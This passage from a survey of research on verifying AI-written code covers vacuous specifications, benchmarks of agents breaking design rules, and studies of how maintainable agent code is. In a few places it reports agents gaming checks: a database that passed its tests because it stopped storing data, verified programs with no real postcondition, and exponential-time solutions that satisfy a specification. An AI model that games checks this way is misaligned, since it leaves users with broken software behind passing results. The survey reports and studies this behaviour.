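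Experts miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (2026) discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements common to two lists. It requires every returned element to occur in both lists, without duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies this one too. In the paper's terms, the specification is sound, because it accepts every correct program, but not complete, because it also accepts some incorrect ones.

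A high verification rate can therefore mean very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method for generating Dafny programs. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. Dafny had checked, for example, that these programs would terminate, but not that they would return the right answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification, although a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference.

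Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that always requires this reference, but 11.5% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of Rust programming problems, and 14.8% failed on another. This is most likely because the specifications left out part of the task, though faulty tests or errors in translating the programs to Rust could account for some failures.

### How well AI writes proofs and specifications

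Models have become much better at writing the proofs. In DafnyBench, a model is given a program and its specification with the proof hints removed. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best score rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% in a later one. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a prover that nearly saturates the established benchmarks. On a harder set of statements about translated Rust programs, the prover proved 1,054 of 2,000.

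Whole projects are harder, because changing one function can break proofs elsewhere. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 43 real projects, in which people supply the specifications and agents write both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27 projects. Agents sometimes avoided a difficult proof by choosing a simpler algorithm that met the same specification. People had reviewed every specification, but some still contained errors, which were discovered because agents could submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy.

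Verification has also reached software already in wide use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains the method. The system converted existing fuzz tests into specifications. Fuzz tests feed a program random data to try to make it crash. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB would cause a crash, and found hundreds of bugs in the process. The proofs give strong guarantees about memory errors, but they don't show that a library returns correct answers.

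It's harder to measure how well models write specifications. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested whether specifications that models from late 2025 wrote for HumanEval accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28% of the problems. But a specification counted as accepting an output only if a model could prove it. When the same model attempted those proofs for specifications written by experts, it completed them for only 30% of the problems, so the low score reflects weak proving at least as much as weak specifications.

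Existing code can also mislead a model about what the code is supposed to do. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), researchers gave models a requirement together with an incorrect program. The models wrote a valid specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the programs. For a smaller number, they wrote a specification that the incorrect program satisfied, more often because they had followed the program's mistake than because the specification was too weak. A developer who asks one model for the code and then for its specification may get the same misunderstanding in both.

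Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and modelling the system. They work for a verification company, but the results above suggest the same thing.

### What a specification can cover

Many hidden flaws violate requirements that someone could have specified. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The altered database passed the tests, but a specification could require that saved data survive a restart. A specification can be just as precise about access, for example by requiring that no sequence of requests let one customer read another's records. A working exploit can also serve as a test for a security flaw.

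A specification can also limit running time by capping the number of steps for an input of a given size. Without a cap, a program that sorts a list by trying every possible order until it finds the right one could be proved correct, even though 20 different items have more than two quintillion orders. *P³* (2026) notes that on two benchmarks without such limits, agents sometimes satisfy the specification with exponential-time algorithms.

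A specification of behaviour does not, however, cover clarity, because by design it leaves out how the program is written. Yang and colleagues define one as a statement about only the input and the output. The agent that copies forty lines instead of calling an existing function therefore satisfies the same specification as one that calls it. A project can add mechanical limits, such as a maximum function length, but a programmer can meet a length limit by splitting one clear function into ten confusing pieces.

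Fit with a design is only partly testable. Developers can turn some design constraints into tests, such as a ban on one part of a program calling another directly, but deciding whether a new component belongs in the design usually takes judgement. It is harder still to test how easily a program can be changed in ways nobody has foreseen. The developers of a shop's website could require that adding a currency involve editing just one file, but only if they have already thought of adding currencies.

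## Checking design rules that no test enforces

A team can write a test for a design constraint only if somebody knows the constraint exists. Most constraints are scattered through old code reviews, so the team has to recover the rule first and then choose an oracle, which is whatever decides whether the work is right. Researchers have tried using AI models that read the patch, tests written for the rule, and programs that inspect the code's structure as oracles.

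### Mining rules from code reviews

Yu and colleagues built SWE-Shield, the benchmark that includes Django's duplicate-rows bug, by collecting constraints from review discussions in six open-source projects. A language model reads each discussion six comments at a time and extracts each suggestion separately, along with the reviewers' reasons, because one comment may address both speed and code structure. The system then compares the code before and after the review to check whether the developer adopted each suggestion. It keeps rejected suggestions because they may suit other circumstances.

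Reviewers may also discuss the same rule in several pull requests, so a clustering program groups suggestions about similar problems, with some extra weight for those from the same discussion. A model then merges each group into one constraint or splits it into several. Each constraint states a design problem, one or more ways to handle it, and when each one applies.

One design rule is that Django's function for locking a file should catch only `BlockingIOError`, which means another program holds the lock. An agent's patch caught every `OSError`, a broader class that includes disk and permission failures, so Django could treat a disk fault as a locked file.

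The system extracted 10,885 constraints, and two experienced developers judged 90.4% of a sample of 374 to be valid. Yu and colleagues then matched constraints to benchmark issues. Some constraints came from the review of the pull request that fixed the issue, and others dealt with similar changes elsewhere in the project. Annotators checked all 2,458 matches and kept 1,787, covering 495 issues.

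### Test results and design compliance

Three models judge each patch against its constraints and vote "satisfied", "violated" or, if a constraint does not apply to the patch, "neutral". A patch satisfies the design if at least one constraint applies and the patch meets every constraint that applies. The first four rows below use harder tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and the other three use SWE-bench Verified.

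| Agent and model | Passed tests | Satisfied the design | Broke a constraint | No constraint applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 41.5% | 39.9% | 18.6% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | 18.2% | 40.7% | 43.1% | 16.2% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 30.4% | 39.1% | 41.1% | 19.8% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.7% | 50.2% | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | 70.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% |
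| Sonar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 21.0% |

On the harder tasks, the pass rate more than triples from the weakest agent model to the strongest, but design satisfaction varies by only 11 points. Live-SWE-agent passed the tests on 77% of its issues, but it both passed the tests and satisfied the design on only 35%. These models date from 2025, so their scores are probably out of date.

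Live-SWE-agent's 42.8% satisfaction rate covers all its patches, including the 21% to which no constraint applied, so fewer than 57.2% broke a rule. Where at least one constraint applied, its patches satisfied the design about 54% of the time.

Yu and colleagues measured the association between test results and design satisfaction with Cramér's V. For two yes-or-no results, the formula is:

V = √(χ² / n)

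Here n is the number of patches, and χ² measures how far the counts depart from what we would expect if the two results were unrelated. V ranges from 0, when there is no association, to 1, when either result completely determines the other. Of Lingxi's 242 patches, 170 passed the tests, and 62 of those (36%) satisfied the design. Of the 72 that failed, 17 (24%) satisfied it. With a standard correction for tables of this size, χ² is 3.24 and V is 0.116. Lingxi had the highest V of any agent, but even this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). For the other six agents, V was below 0.07.

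This is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. Yu and colleagues write that they excluded neutral results, but the published percentages for Lingxi and Live-SWE-agent match their reported statistics only if patches with no applicable constraint are counted as not satisfying the design. The calculation seems to group these patches with ones that broke a rule. Mistakes by the AI verifier would also make a real association look smaller. If it misjudged one patch in five, at random and in either direction, a true difference of 20 percentage points would appear as 12.

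In another experiment, the agents received the constraints for each issue and revised their first patches. The share of patches that broke a constraint fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. After revising, all the models except GPT-5 passed fewer tests. If the verifier's judgements are right, not knowing the rules is only part of the reason agents break them. One agent was told to reuse a project's existing minimum and maximum functions, but its revised patch did so only in some cases and used its own version in others.

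### How reliable the AI verifier is

At least two of the three models agreed in 95% of cases, but with three possible answers, models choosing at random would do so 78% of the time. Models can also agree because they make the same mistake. Agreement with people is a more useful measure, and two developers who assessed the verifier's judgements on 318 patches agreed with it on 80.8%. A maintainer could use a verifier like this to decide what to look at first, but would wrongly reject a fair number of patches by following it automatically.

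Some of the constraints also depend on hindsight. When a rule comes from the review of the pull request that fixed the issue, the reviewer may have stated it only after seeing the developer's first attempt. An agent starting from the code from before the fix may have no way of knowing the rule. A human contributor would have been in the same position, but could have responded to the review.

Yu and colleagues also found that some patches the projects had merged did not fully follow the relevant constraints, but they don't report how many. A baseline like the human patches in METR's study of maintainers would show how many violations a project tolerates in practice. Without one, we can't treat the share of patches that broke a constraint as the share that maintainers would reject.

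### Turning review comments into tests

A rule that affects behaviour can have its own test, so it doesn't need an AI verifier. In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 303 tasks with such tests across 75 Python projects. They began with comments in which reviewers had asked for something beyond the reported fix. An AI agent found a place in another project where the rule behind a comment would also make sense, planted a bug there, and wrote one test for the bug and another for the rule.

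In one task, a program that exports data tables should raise an error when given a type of number it can't export. The functional test checks for the error, and the constraint test checks that the message names the unsupported type so the user knows what to fix.

Each task comes with two reference fixes, one that passes only the functional test and one that also passes the constraint test. Together they show that a patch can fix the bug with or without following the rule. He et al. also inspected every task by hand, partly to remove constraint tests that were stricter than the written rule. This makes the tests less likely to reject sound patches, but a test that accepts the reference fix may still reject other reasonable ones.

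Given the design rule in plain language, four models produced 644 patches that passed the functional tests, but 221 of them (34%) failed the accompanying constraint test. When He and colleagues withheld the rule, 346 of 706 such patches (49%) failed. Providing the rule raised the number of patches that passed both tests from 360 to 423, but every model also fixed fewer of the bugs, by 0.7 to 9.9 percentage points. Each model had only one attempt per task in each condition, so some of these changes may be random.

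GPT-5.5 did best, but 67 of its 227 working fixes broke the design rule. For the three stronger models, the hardest rules included those that required a fix to cover related cases or release resources properly. These models did better on rules that missing values be kept distinct from empty ones. A narrow fix at the reported location often satisfies that kind of rule, but it can easily miss related cases.

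SWE-Gate uses rules that a natural fix could violate, so its 34% doesn't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work. It excludes review comments about naming, formatting and anything else that tests couldn't check, and about half of its tasks concern how a program reports errors. It is best understood as a way to find missing tests in old reviews, and it leaves out many of the structural rules that projects most need reviewers to check.

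### Inspecting the shape of the code

A structural oracle examines how code is written instead of running it. In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 21 small C++ projects, each designed around one maintainability problem, such as duplicated logic or unnecessary links between components. A solution must pass both hidden functional tests and a structural check written for that project.

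The simplest task involves a function called `add`, which at first needs to handle only whole numbers. Over three steps, the agent extends it to other number types. It can write a separate definition for each type (an overload) or a single generic definition (a template) from which the compiler produces the versions it needs. Both give the right sums, but the structural oracle rejects the overloads because it requires generic code and allows at most one definition for a specific type. Zhu and colleagues write that 17 of the 23 systems they tested passed the functional tests but failed this check, although their summary table gives 13.

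The reasoning is that each new number type would require another overload but no change to the template. That may prove true, but overloads are also a legitimate choice. A template like the one in the paper would also accept two text strings and join them. A team that wants `add` to accept only four types might reasonably prefer to write an overload for each.

Other checks depend even more on how the code is written. One task asks for a short form of a search filter, which the agent is supposed to send through the project's existing validation code. The published part of the oracle rejects a patch if the text it searches contains either of two standard C++ functions for handling numbers. A duplicate parser that used neither function would pass that check. In another task, the oracle checks that the patch follows the project's existing pattern by looking for a new type with a name such as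 `SortView` or `IHitSorting`. An equally narrow interface with an unexpected name might fail.

Zhu and colleagues tested each oracle on intended solutions, shortcuts and near misses, and revised it until it reliably told them apart. This guards against misjudging the alternatives they considered. To find out how often the oracles wrongly reject other solutions, independent C++ developers could write their own and review the ones that fail.

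The systems solved 36.2% of the tasks on average. They solved 53.5% of the small tasks but only 20.6% of those with several steps, in which each change builds on the last. Early design choices that caused trouble later could explain the drop, but so could other differences between the two groups of tasks, or solutions that didn't compile or gave the wrong answer. The agents could not run commands to find and fix such errors. Of 483 attempts, 239 passed the functional tests, and 64 of those (27%) failed only the structural check. That 27% is a better measure of hidden structural flaws than the drop in overall success, though it still depends on whether each oracle is fair.

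### Architectural smells in Java projects

Some structural problems are common enough that a tool can look for them without knowing a project's own rules. Software engineers call these architectural smells. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, counted four kinds: circular dependencies, packages that depend on less stable ones, components with too many incoming and outgoing links, and oversized packages.

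One study compared 74 Java projects that had started using coding agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of doing so when they were selected. The comparison covered up to six months before and after adoption. The number of smells in the adopting projects barely changed relative to the others, rising by an estimated 1.1% (p = 0.82), while the amount of code grew by 12.8%.

Smells per thousand lines, a common measure, fell by 6.7% because there was more code, so the drop doesn't show that agents improved the architecture. If a project with 100 smells in 50,000 lines grows to 56,400 lines and keeps the same 100 smells, its rate drops from 2.0 to about 1.8.

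The result is some evidence that agents don't quickly fill established projects with tangled dependencies. A modest effect is still possible, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in smells runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%. The analysis tool also failed on some projects, especially the largest.

Larsen and Moghaddam's result also doesn't contradict SWE-Shield. It concerns general patterns in the links between components, whereas most constraints in code reviews are more specific. A patch that catches too many kinds of error, for example, creates no circular dependency, and the smell detector has no record of what the project's developers intended.

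### Enforcing agent instructions

Many teams now write down some of their rules for coding agents in an agent instruction file, often called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which is kept in the project. *CONTEXTCOV* (Sharma, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public projects with such files. The file may list which commands to run, which style to follow and which parts of the program may use one another, but an agent can read an instruction and still not follow it.

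Sharma's system, ContextCov, turns the instructions into checks. It first uses the file's headings to work out where each rule applies, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" doesn't become a rule for the whole project. Then one language model rewrites each rule as a complete statement, and another writes the code to enforce it. Developers can inspect and edit the checks before using them.

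The type of check depends on the rule. The instruction file for Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, forbids the command `npm run compile`, so ContextCov puts a small program in front of `npm` to block that command. For rules about code style, ContextCov searches the parsed code for forbidden patterns. It checks rules about architecture against file locations and a map of which files import which others. VS Code also forbids one component from using another's storage keys as a shortcut. Recognising this requires some understanding of the code's purpose, so an AI judge checks for it and issues a warning without blocking the change.

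Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 SWE-bench tasks. The projects' old versions had no agent instructions, so a model wrote instruction files based on their documentation and settings. ContextCov produced 788 checks, which flagged 5,435 possible violations in the existing code. Human reviewers confirmed 82.8% of a sample of 384 flagged violations. The review measured false alarms but not how many violations the checks missed.

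With feedback from the checks, 88.3% of the agent's final patches had no detected violations, compared with 67.0% when the agent only had the instruction file. The same checks scored the patches, so this mainly shows that an agent can satisfy a check when told exactly why it failed. A maintainer might not see the same improvement. A third version, with feedback from an AI critic, produced 50.3% clean patches, but Sharma reports exactly the same count of clean patches and average number of violations when the critic did the scoring, so one set of figures may be a mistake.

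The benchmark's own tests are a more independent measure. The agent resolved 172 issues with ContextCov and 159 with the instruction file alone. Enforcing the rules did not seem to make it worse at fixing bugs, whereas extra constraints often reduced the pass rate in SWE-Shield and SWE-Gate. The specific error messages may have helped, but the generated rules were probably also easier to follow.

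When a rule is ambiguous, ContextCov interprets it strictly. For example, given "Use pnpm", it blocks three alternative package managers everywhere, even if the author meant the rule for only one directory. Sharma argues that developers can correct an unnecessary block, whereas an unnoticed violation may stay in the project. But an agent working alone may abandon a valid approach before anyone sees the mistake.

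### When the code already breaks the rule

Strict enforcement also depends on the written rule describing the project correctly. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, November 2026) compared instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects with the code and estimated that about 98% of the instruction files' references to folders and files were correct. When code moved and made a reference outdated, developers or their agents fixed it 61% of the time, mostly in the same change.

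Rules limiting what each part of a program could import were less accurate. Ghimire and Damian confirmed that the code already broke 33 of 184 such rules (18%) on the day they were written. For 26 of the 33, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file. One file barred agents from using a data-handling package in business code, which already imported it in 107 places.

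Many of these rules seem to describe the architecture a team wants. One project told agents not to import the interface library MUI because developers were removing it. The code contained 132 such imports when they wrote the rule and 74 when the study ended, so the rule was useful even though the code had never fully followed it. Few files identify such rules as goals, so an agent that finds a rule and dozens of violations can't be sure whether the team is still working toward the rule or has abandoned it.

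Rules that a system mines from old reviews may be out of date. SWE-Shield checks whether a developer adopted a suggestion at the time, but the project's developers may have reversed that decision since. An AI verifier or a test would then enforce the old rule as consistently as a current one.

Translating a rule into a check introduces further errors. Ghimire and Damian used a language model to turn import rules into checks that a program could run, and the first author corrected the results. The program still flagged 51 rules as broken from the start. Human reviewers could not confirm 18 of these, often because the check did not match what the rule meant. In a sample of 40 rules that appeared to hold, the program had missed violations of 5. About half of the import rules could not be turned into checks, for instance because they named parts of the software that nobody could match to folders.

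Ghimire and Damian recommend that developers mark which rules are goals and list the existing exceptions. A check can then apply to new changes and leave the old violations for later. ContextCov can already limit its checks to the files an agent has changed, but that isn't quite enough, because those files may have contained forbidden imports before the agent started. In their analysis of later changes, Ghimire and Damian counted a violation only if a change added a forbidden import without removing the same one elsewhere. Under that rule, the project replacing MUI could move its remaining MUI imports, but an agent could not add another.

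## Measuring maintainability by how later changes go

Teams adopt most design rules because they expect code that follows them to be easier to change later. Technical debt is the extra future work that a quick but awkward solution causes.

A maintainer who rejects a working patch for poor code quality is predicting that the code will be hard to change later. Researchers have tried to measure this difficulty either by scoring the code as it stands or by having somebody make a later change and seeing how it goes.

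### Scoring the code as it stands

A static metric is a number calculated from the source code without running it. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. For simple code, it is the number of decisions plus one. This Python function works out a delivery fee:

```python
def fee(weight, member):
    if member:
        return 0
    if weight > 20:
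        return 15
    return 5
```

A function that makes two decisions has a cyclomatic complexity of 3. A related metric, cognitive complexity, adds a penalty for nesting, because the reader has to keep the outer condition in mind. Two `if` statements score a total of 2 if one follows the other, and 3 if one is inside the other. Other metrics measure size or duplication. If 80 lines of a 1,000-line program repeat other lines, its duplication is 8%.

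These numbers are quick to compute and consistent, but they can miss differences that matter to the next programmer. In Python, `prices[item]` and `prices.get(item, 0)` both look up a price. Each is one line with no branches, so they score the same on complexity and size. But if the item isn't in `prices`, the first raises an error and the second returns a price of zero. A programmer who later adds a warning for unknown items could easily make a mistake with the second version, because the program continues as if the item were free.

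### The same change on human and agent code

A more direct test gives the same programmer the same later task twice, starting from two versions of the code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this with AI agents in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* Their system, CodeThread, deletes the bodies of certain functions from the original human code in a benchmark task. A language model describes what the missing code should do, and an agent writes a replacement. CodeThread keeps the agent's version only if it passes every test of existing behaviour and still fails every test for the issue in the benchmark task. The agent then tries to fix that issue twice, once starting from its own version and once from the human one.

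Patel and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents fixed fewer issues when they started from agent code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. The results were equal in one combination, and in the other three agents did better when they started from agent code, by 0.8 to 6.2 points.

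Some of these differences come from very few tasks. The 6.2-point difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a set of feature requests is one task out of 16. Pooling the 406 tasks that all four models share is more informative, and it gives an average loss of 5.5 points on agent code. GLM 4.7 lost 9.6 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 lost 6.2 each. GPT-5 fixed 187 issues from either starting point, so it lost nothing.

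Each agent had only one attempt per version, so some of the differences are random. But across the full dataset, an agent succeeded when starting from only one of the two versions in 454 cases, and in 64.3% of them that was the human version. Random variation alone would have split these cases about evenly.

Among the cases where only one of the two starting versions led to success, differences in static metrics (cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and size) were not significantly associated with which version it was. But when an AI judge found that the agent's version changed how the code checked its inputs or handled errors, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92).

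In one C program, for example, the human-written function returned zero if an operation failed. The agent's version checked the error message for certain words and, if it found them, printed the error and continued. It passed the existing tests, but this difference made the later task fail.

Most of the loss is still unexplained. Patel and colleagues had an AI judge examine 262 cases in which the agent's version behaved or worked differently and only the human version led to success. The judge traced the failing test to that difference in 54 cases (21%). The task descriptions may also have caused some of the differences. One published example includes an instruction to raise an error if two inputs have incompatible dimensions, but its step-by-step account of the function includes no such check. An agent that follows the description would add validation that the human code doesn't seem to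 have.

The two versions are known to be functionally equivalent only in the behaviour the tests cover. The C function is more an undetected bug than a maintainability problem, and another test could have caught it. CodeThread's 5.5 points therefore reflect the effects of both awkward code and wrong behaviour that nobody had tested for.

### When an agent builds on its own changes

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tried to separate those two effects. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent makes all three changes in order, building on its own work. It also makes the second and third starting from the developers' code, so each later task has two results to compare. The agent never sees the tests used to grade it.

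Five coding systems, each run with both GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 1,996 pairs. All ten combinations solved fewer of the later tasks when they built on their own changes, by 5.6 points on average (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the later loss.

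In 1,349 of the pairs (68%), the agent's own code already failed tests from an earlier task. In 28% of these, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so the next one started without a feature it might need. Agents solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often when they started from code with earlier failures than when they started from the developers' code. They also seldom repaired the earlier failure, and only 1.9% of these runs ended with all tests passing, compared with 23.7% of the matching runs from the developers' code.

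An agent can also spread an old mistake. In one project, an agent had to add a function that reads a patch from text. Its code split the text into lines and lost the line endings, which made the hidden tests fail. When the next task required another part of the program to accept text, the agent reused the same approach and failed again.

In the other 647 pairs, the agent's code passed all the earlier tests. Pan and colleagues removed 10 in which the agent had already solved the next task and 18 that they couldn't check. In the remaining 619, agents solved the new task without breaking earlier work 57.0% of the time when they started from their own code and 54.3% when they started from the developers'. The 2.7-point difference in favour of agent code has a 95% interval from −0.5 to +6.1, so the true difference could easily be zero.

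Pan and colleagues conclude that agents' code makes later work go worse mainly because agents leave failing tests behind, not because the code is harder to change. Their data fit that conclusion, but the result is less decisive if we count only whether the agent solved the new task. On that measure, agents did 1.1 points worse when they started from their own code, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so the data are still compatible with a loss of three points.

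Code that passes the tests can cause trouble later. In a scheduling library, an agent had to make old code work under Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developer defined a replacement once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places that the task used. Both solutions passed the tests for that task and the next. On the third task, the agent built on its own version and 8 of 10 tests failed, because later code from the project's history relied on the shared replacement. The narrow fix did cause problems, but the comparison favours the developer, since the project's programmers might have written the later code differently if they had merged the agent's version.

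### What could reconcile the two results

CodeThread includes only code that passed its tests, so the closest comparison in SWE-Maintain is with the 619 pairs whose starting code passed. The loss on the new task in those pairs was about one point, so the two results agree less closely than they appear to from the average losses of 5.5 and 5.6 points.

| | CodeThread | SWE-Maintain, starting code passes earlier tests |
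|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 406 shared tasks with each of four models | 619 pairs |
| Change in tasks solved on agent code | −5.5 points | −1.1 points |
| Projects | 78, in 10 languages | 50, in Python, with a median of 1,744 lines |
| Files in the human solution to a later task | 3.3 on average | 1 at the median |
| Pure refactoring | Included | Excluded |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

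The tests may account for part of the gap. SWE-Maintain checks the starting code with tests written specifically for the behaviour the agent has just added. CodeThread uses a project's existing tests, which had already missed the bug that the later task is about, so more differences in behaviour could go undetected. To find out, researchers could write tests for the changes in input and error handling that Patel and colleagues' judge identified, discard the versions that fail, and measure how much of the loss remains.

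CodeThread also discards an agent's version if it passes any of the tests for the later issue. This keeps the two tasks separate, but it can remove cases where the agent's approach would have made the later fix easier. Depending on the model, the comparison included 186 to 233 of the 441 eligible SWE-bench Verified tasks. SWE-Maintain removed only the 10 pairs in which the later task was already complete.

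Project size could matter because an agent can read most of a 1,744-line program before changing it, so a confusing structure may not hinder it much. CodeThread's largest drop was on SWE-Bench Pro, where the human fixes change 5.2 files on average. But GPT-5 showed no drop on the same benchmark, so large tasks don't always produce one. Neither study varied project size while keeping everything else the same.

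Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, so it should depend heavily on the existing structure. In CodeThread, agents lost 8.2 points on refactoring tasks, 6.3 on new features and 4.1 on bug fixes. SWE-Maintain leaves out pure refactoring because its tests have to detect some change in behaviour. This could hide some of the loss, but it explains little of the disagreement. Removing every task that involves refactoring from CodeThread's pooled results only reduces the average loss from 5.5 points to 4.8.

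The choice of models could explain much more. Within CodeThread, GPT-5 and GLM 4.7 differ by 9.6 points, more than twice the gap between the two studies. SWE-Maintain used newer models, which may be better at working with code organised in unexpected ways.

Both comparisons may also favour human code because models could have seen it in training. An agent might recall a fix more easily when the surrounding code matches the original project. Repeating CodeThread on private projects would remove that advantage.

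Both studies give reason to doubt the usual metrics. Pan and colleagues compared six properties of the agents' earlier changes, such as complexity and the number of extra lines, and none predicted when agent code that passed its checks would make the next task fail. They had only 36 such failures to analyse, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Still, when agents do the later work, a team would probably learn more from testing how the code handles errors than from calculating its complexity.

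Whether an agent completes a task also doesn't show how much work the task took. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compares cleaner and messier versions of code in six matched pairs, using 33 tasks. It found that cleaner code did not change whether agents finished, but that they used fewer resources while working on it. SWE-Maintain found almost no difference in effort between agent code and the developers' code. When agents succeeded starting from both, they used about 3% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on the agent code.

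### Extending the same program many times

Problems that barely show after one or two changes might build up over a longer sequence. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them over three to eight steps. One program searches source code, at first only in Python files, and later steps add other languages and more elaborate search patterns. The instructions describe what the program must do but not how to organise it, so an agent that builds everything around Python may have to rewrite a lot later.

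The benchmark has 196 steps across 36 problems. None of the 15 models tested completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests on 14.8% of the steps. Its score rises to 28.1% if we ignore tests carried over from earlier steps, so broken or unfinished earlier work accounts for much of the failure, as it does in SWE-Maintain.

Orlanski and colleagues also tracked how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complicated functions, which they call structural erosion. They first give each function a weight:

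weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that comes from functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, and two with a complexity of 4 and 9 lines each. Their weights are 72, 12 and 12, so erosion is 72/96, or 75%. If an agent splits the large function into two with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion drops to zero, even if the split makes the program harder to follow.

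Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match patterns of wasteful code, rose in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. The agents' programs were twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as 473 open-source Python projects.

Human programmers weren't given the same problems, which weakens the comparison with human projects. One step in the benchmark adds a whole feature, while a saved change in a real project may alter a single line, so the rates of decline aren't directly comparable. The verbosity measure also uses 137 patterns based partly on wasteful code that the researchers had seen agents write, which makes it more likely to flag agents' programs.

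SlopCodeBench shows that agents' code tends to become more complicated as they extend it, but not that the complexity causes later failures. The share of steps that passed the main tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, and the average cost of a step more than doubled. But the later steps may be harder, and no agent attempted them starting from well-organised human-written code. A prompt asking for cleaner code cut the erosion in GPT-5.5's code by more than half without raising the model's pass rate.

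### When people make the later change

In all these experiments an AI agent does the later work, but in practice people still do most of it. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) estimates that people carry out about 83% of the maintenance on files written by agents. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) puts people's share of later modifications at 87.7%. The first study also found that files written by agents change less often than files written by people. The code may be stable, but it may also be that few people use it or that programmers avoid code they don't understand.

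In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI assistance affects how easily other people can later change the code. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistance and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned each of a new group of developers one of the resulting programs to extend without AI. Of the 151 people who completed a task across the two phases, 95% were professional developers.

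The 75 developers who completed the second phase took a median of 136 minutes on AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on code written without AI. The 37-minute difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56), with a 95% interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower on AI-assisted code. Borg and colleagues also found no significant difference in test coverage or in how productive the developers felt.

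A larger study might find an effect. This one had an 80% chance of detecting a large difference, but only about 57% for a medium one and 17% for a small one. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. About half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers relied on many developers' own estimates of how long they had worked.

The AI-assisted code came from people who preferred to work with AI. More of them were beginners in Java, though the analysis allowed for differences in Java skill. Random assignment in the second phase makes the comparison between starting programs fair, but it can't separate the effect of the AI from the habits of the people who chose to use it.

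An average quality score can mislead. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a large styling library. The program still received the second-highest score in the first phase on CodeHealth, a commercial maintainability metric. CodeHealth averages the scores of a program's files, so adding a lot of tidy code can raise the score while leaving much more code to maintain.

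The experiment took place in late 2024, when most participants used AI for suggestions or chat and stayed closely involved in writing the code. It provides some reassurance about that way of working, but it didn't measure how long people would take to extend code that an agent wrote with little supervision. CodeThread and SWE-Maintain didn't measure that either. Running CodeThread's comparison with human programmers on the second task would do so, but Patel and colleagues considered it too expensive to do at scale.

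### Projects that adopted Cursor

Controlled experiments last a few hours or a few changes, while technical debt may take months to matter. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The study dated adoption from the first Cursor settings file in each project and compared the changes that followed with those in 1,380 similar projects without such files.

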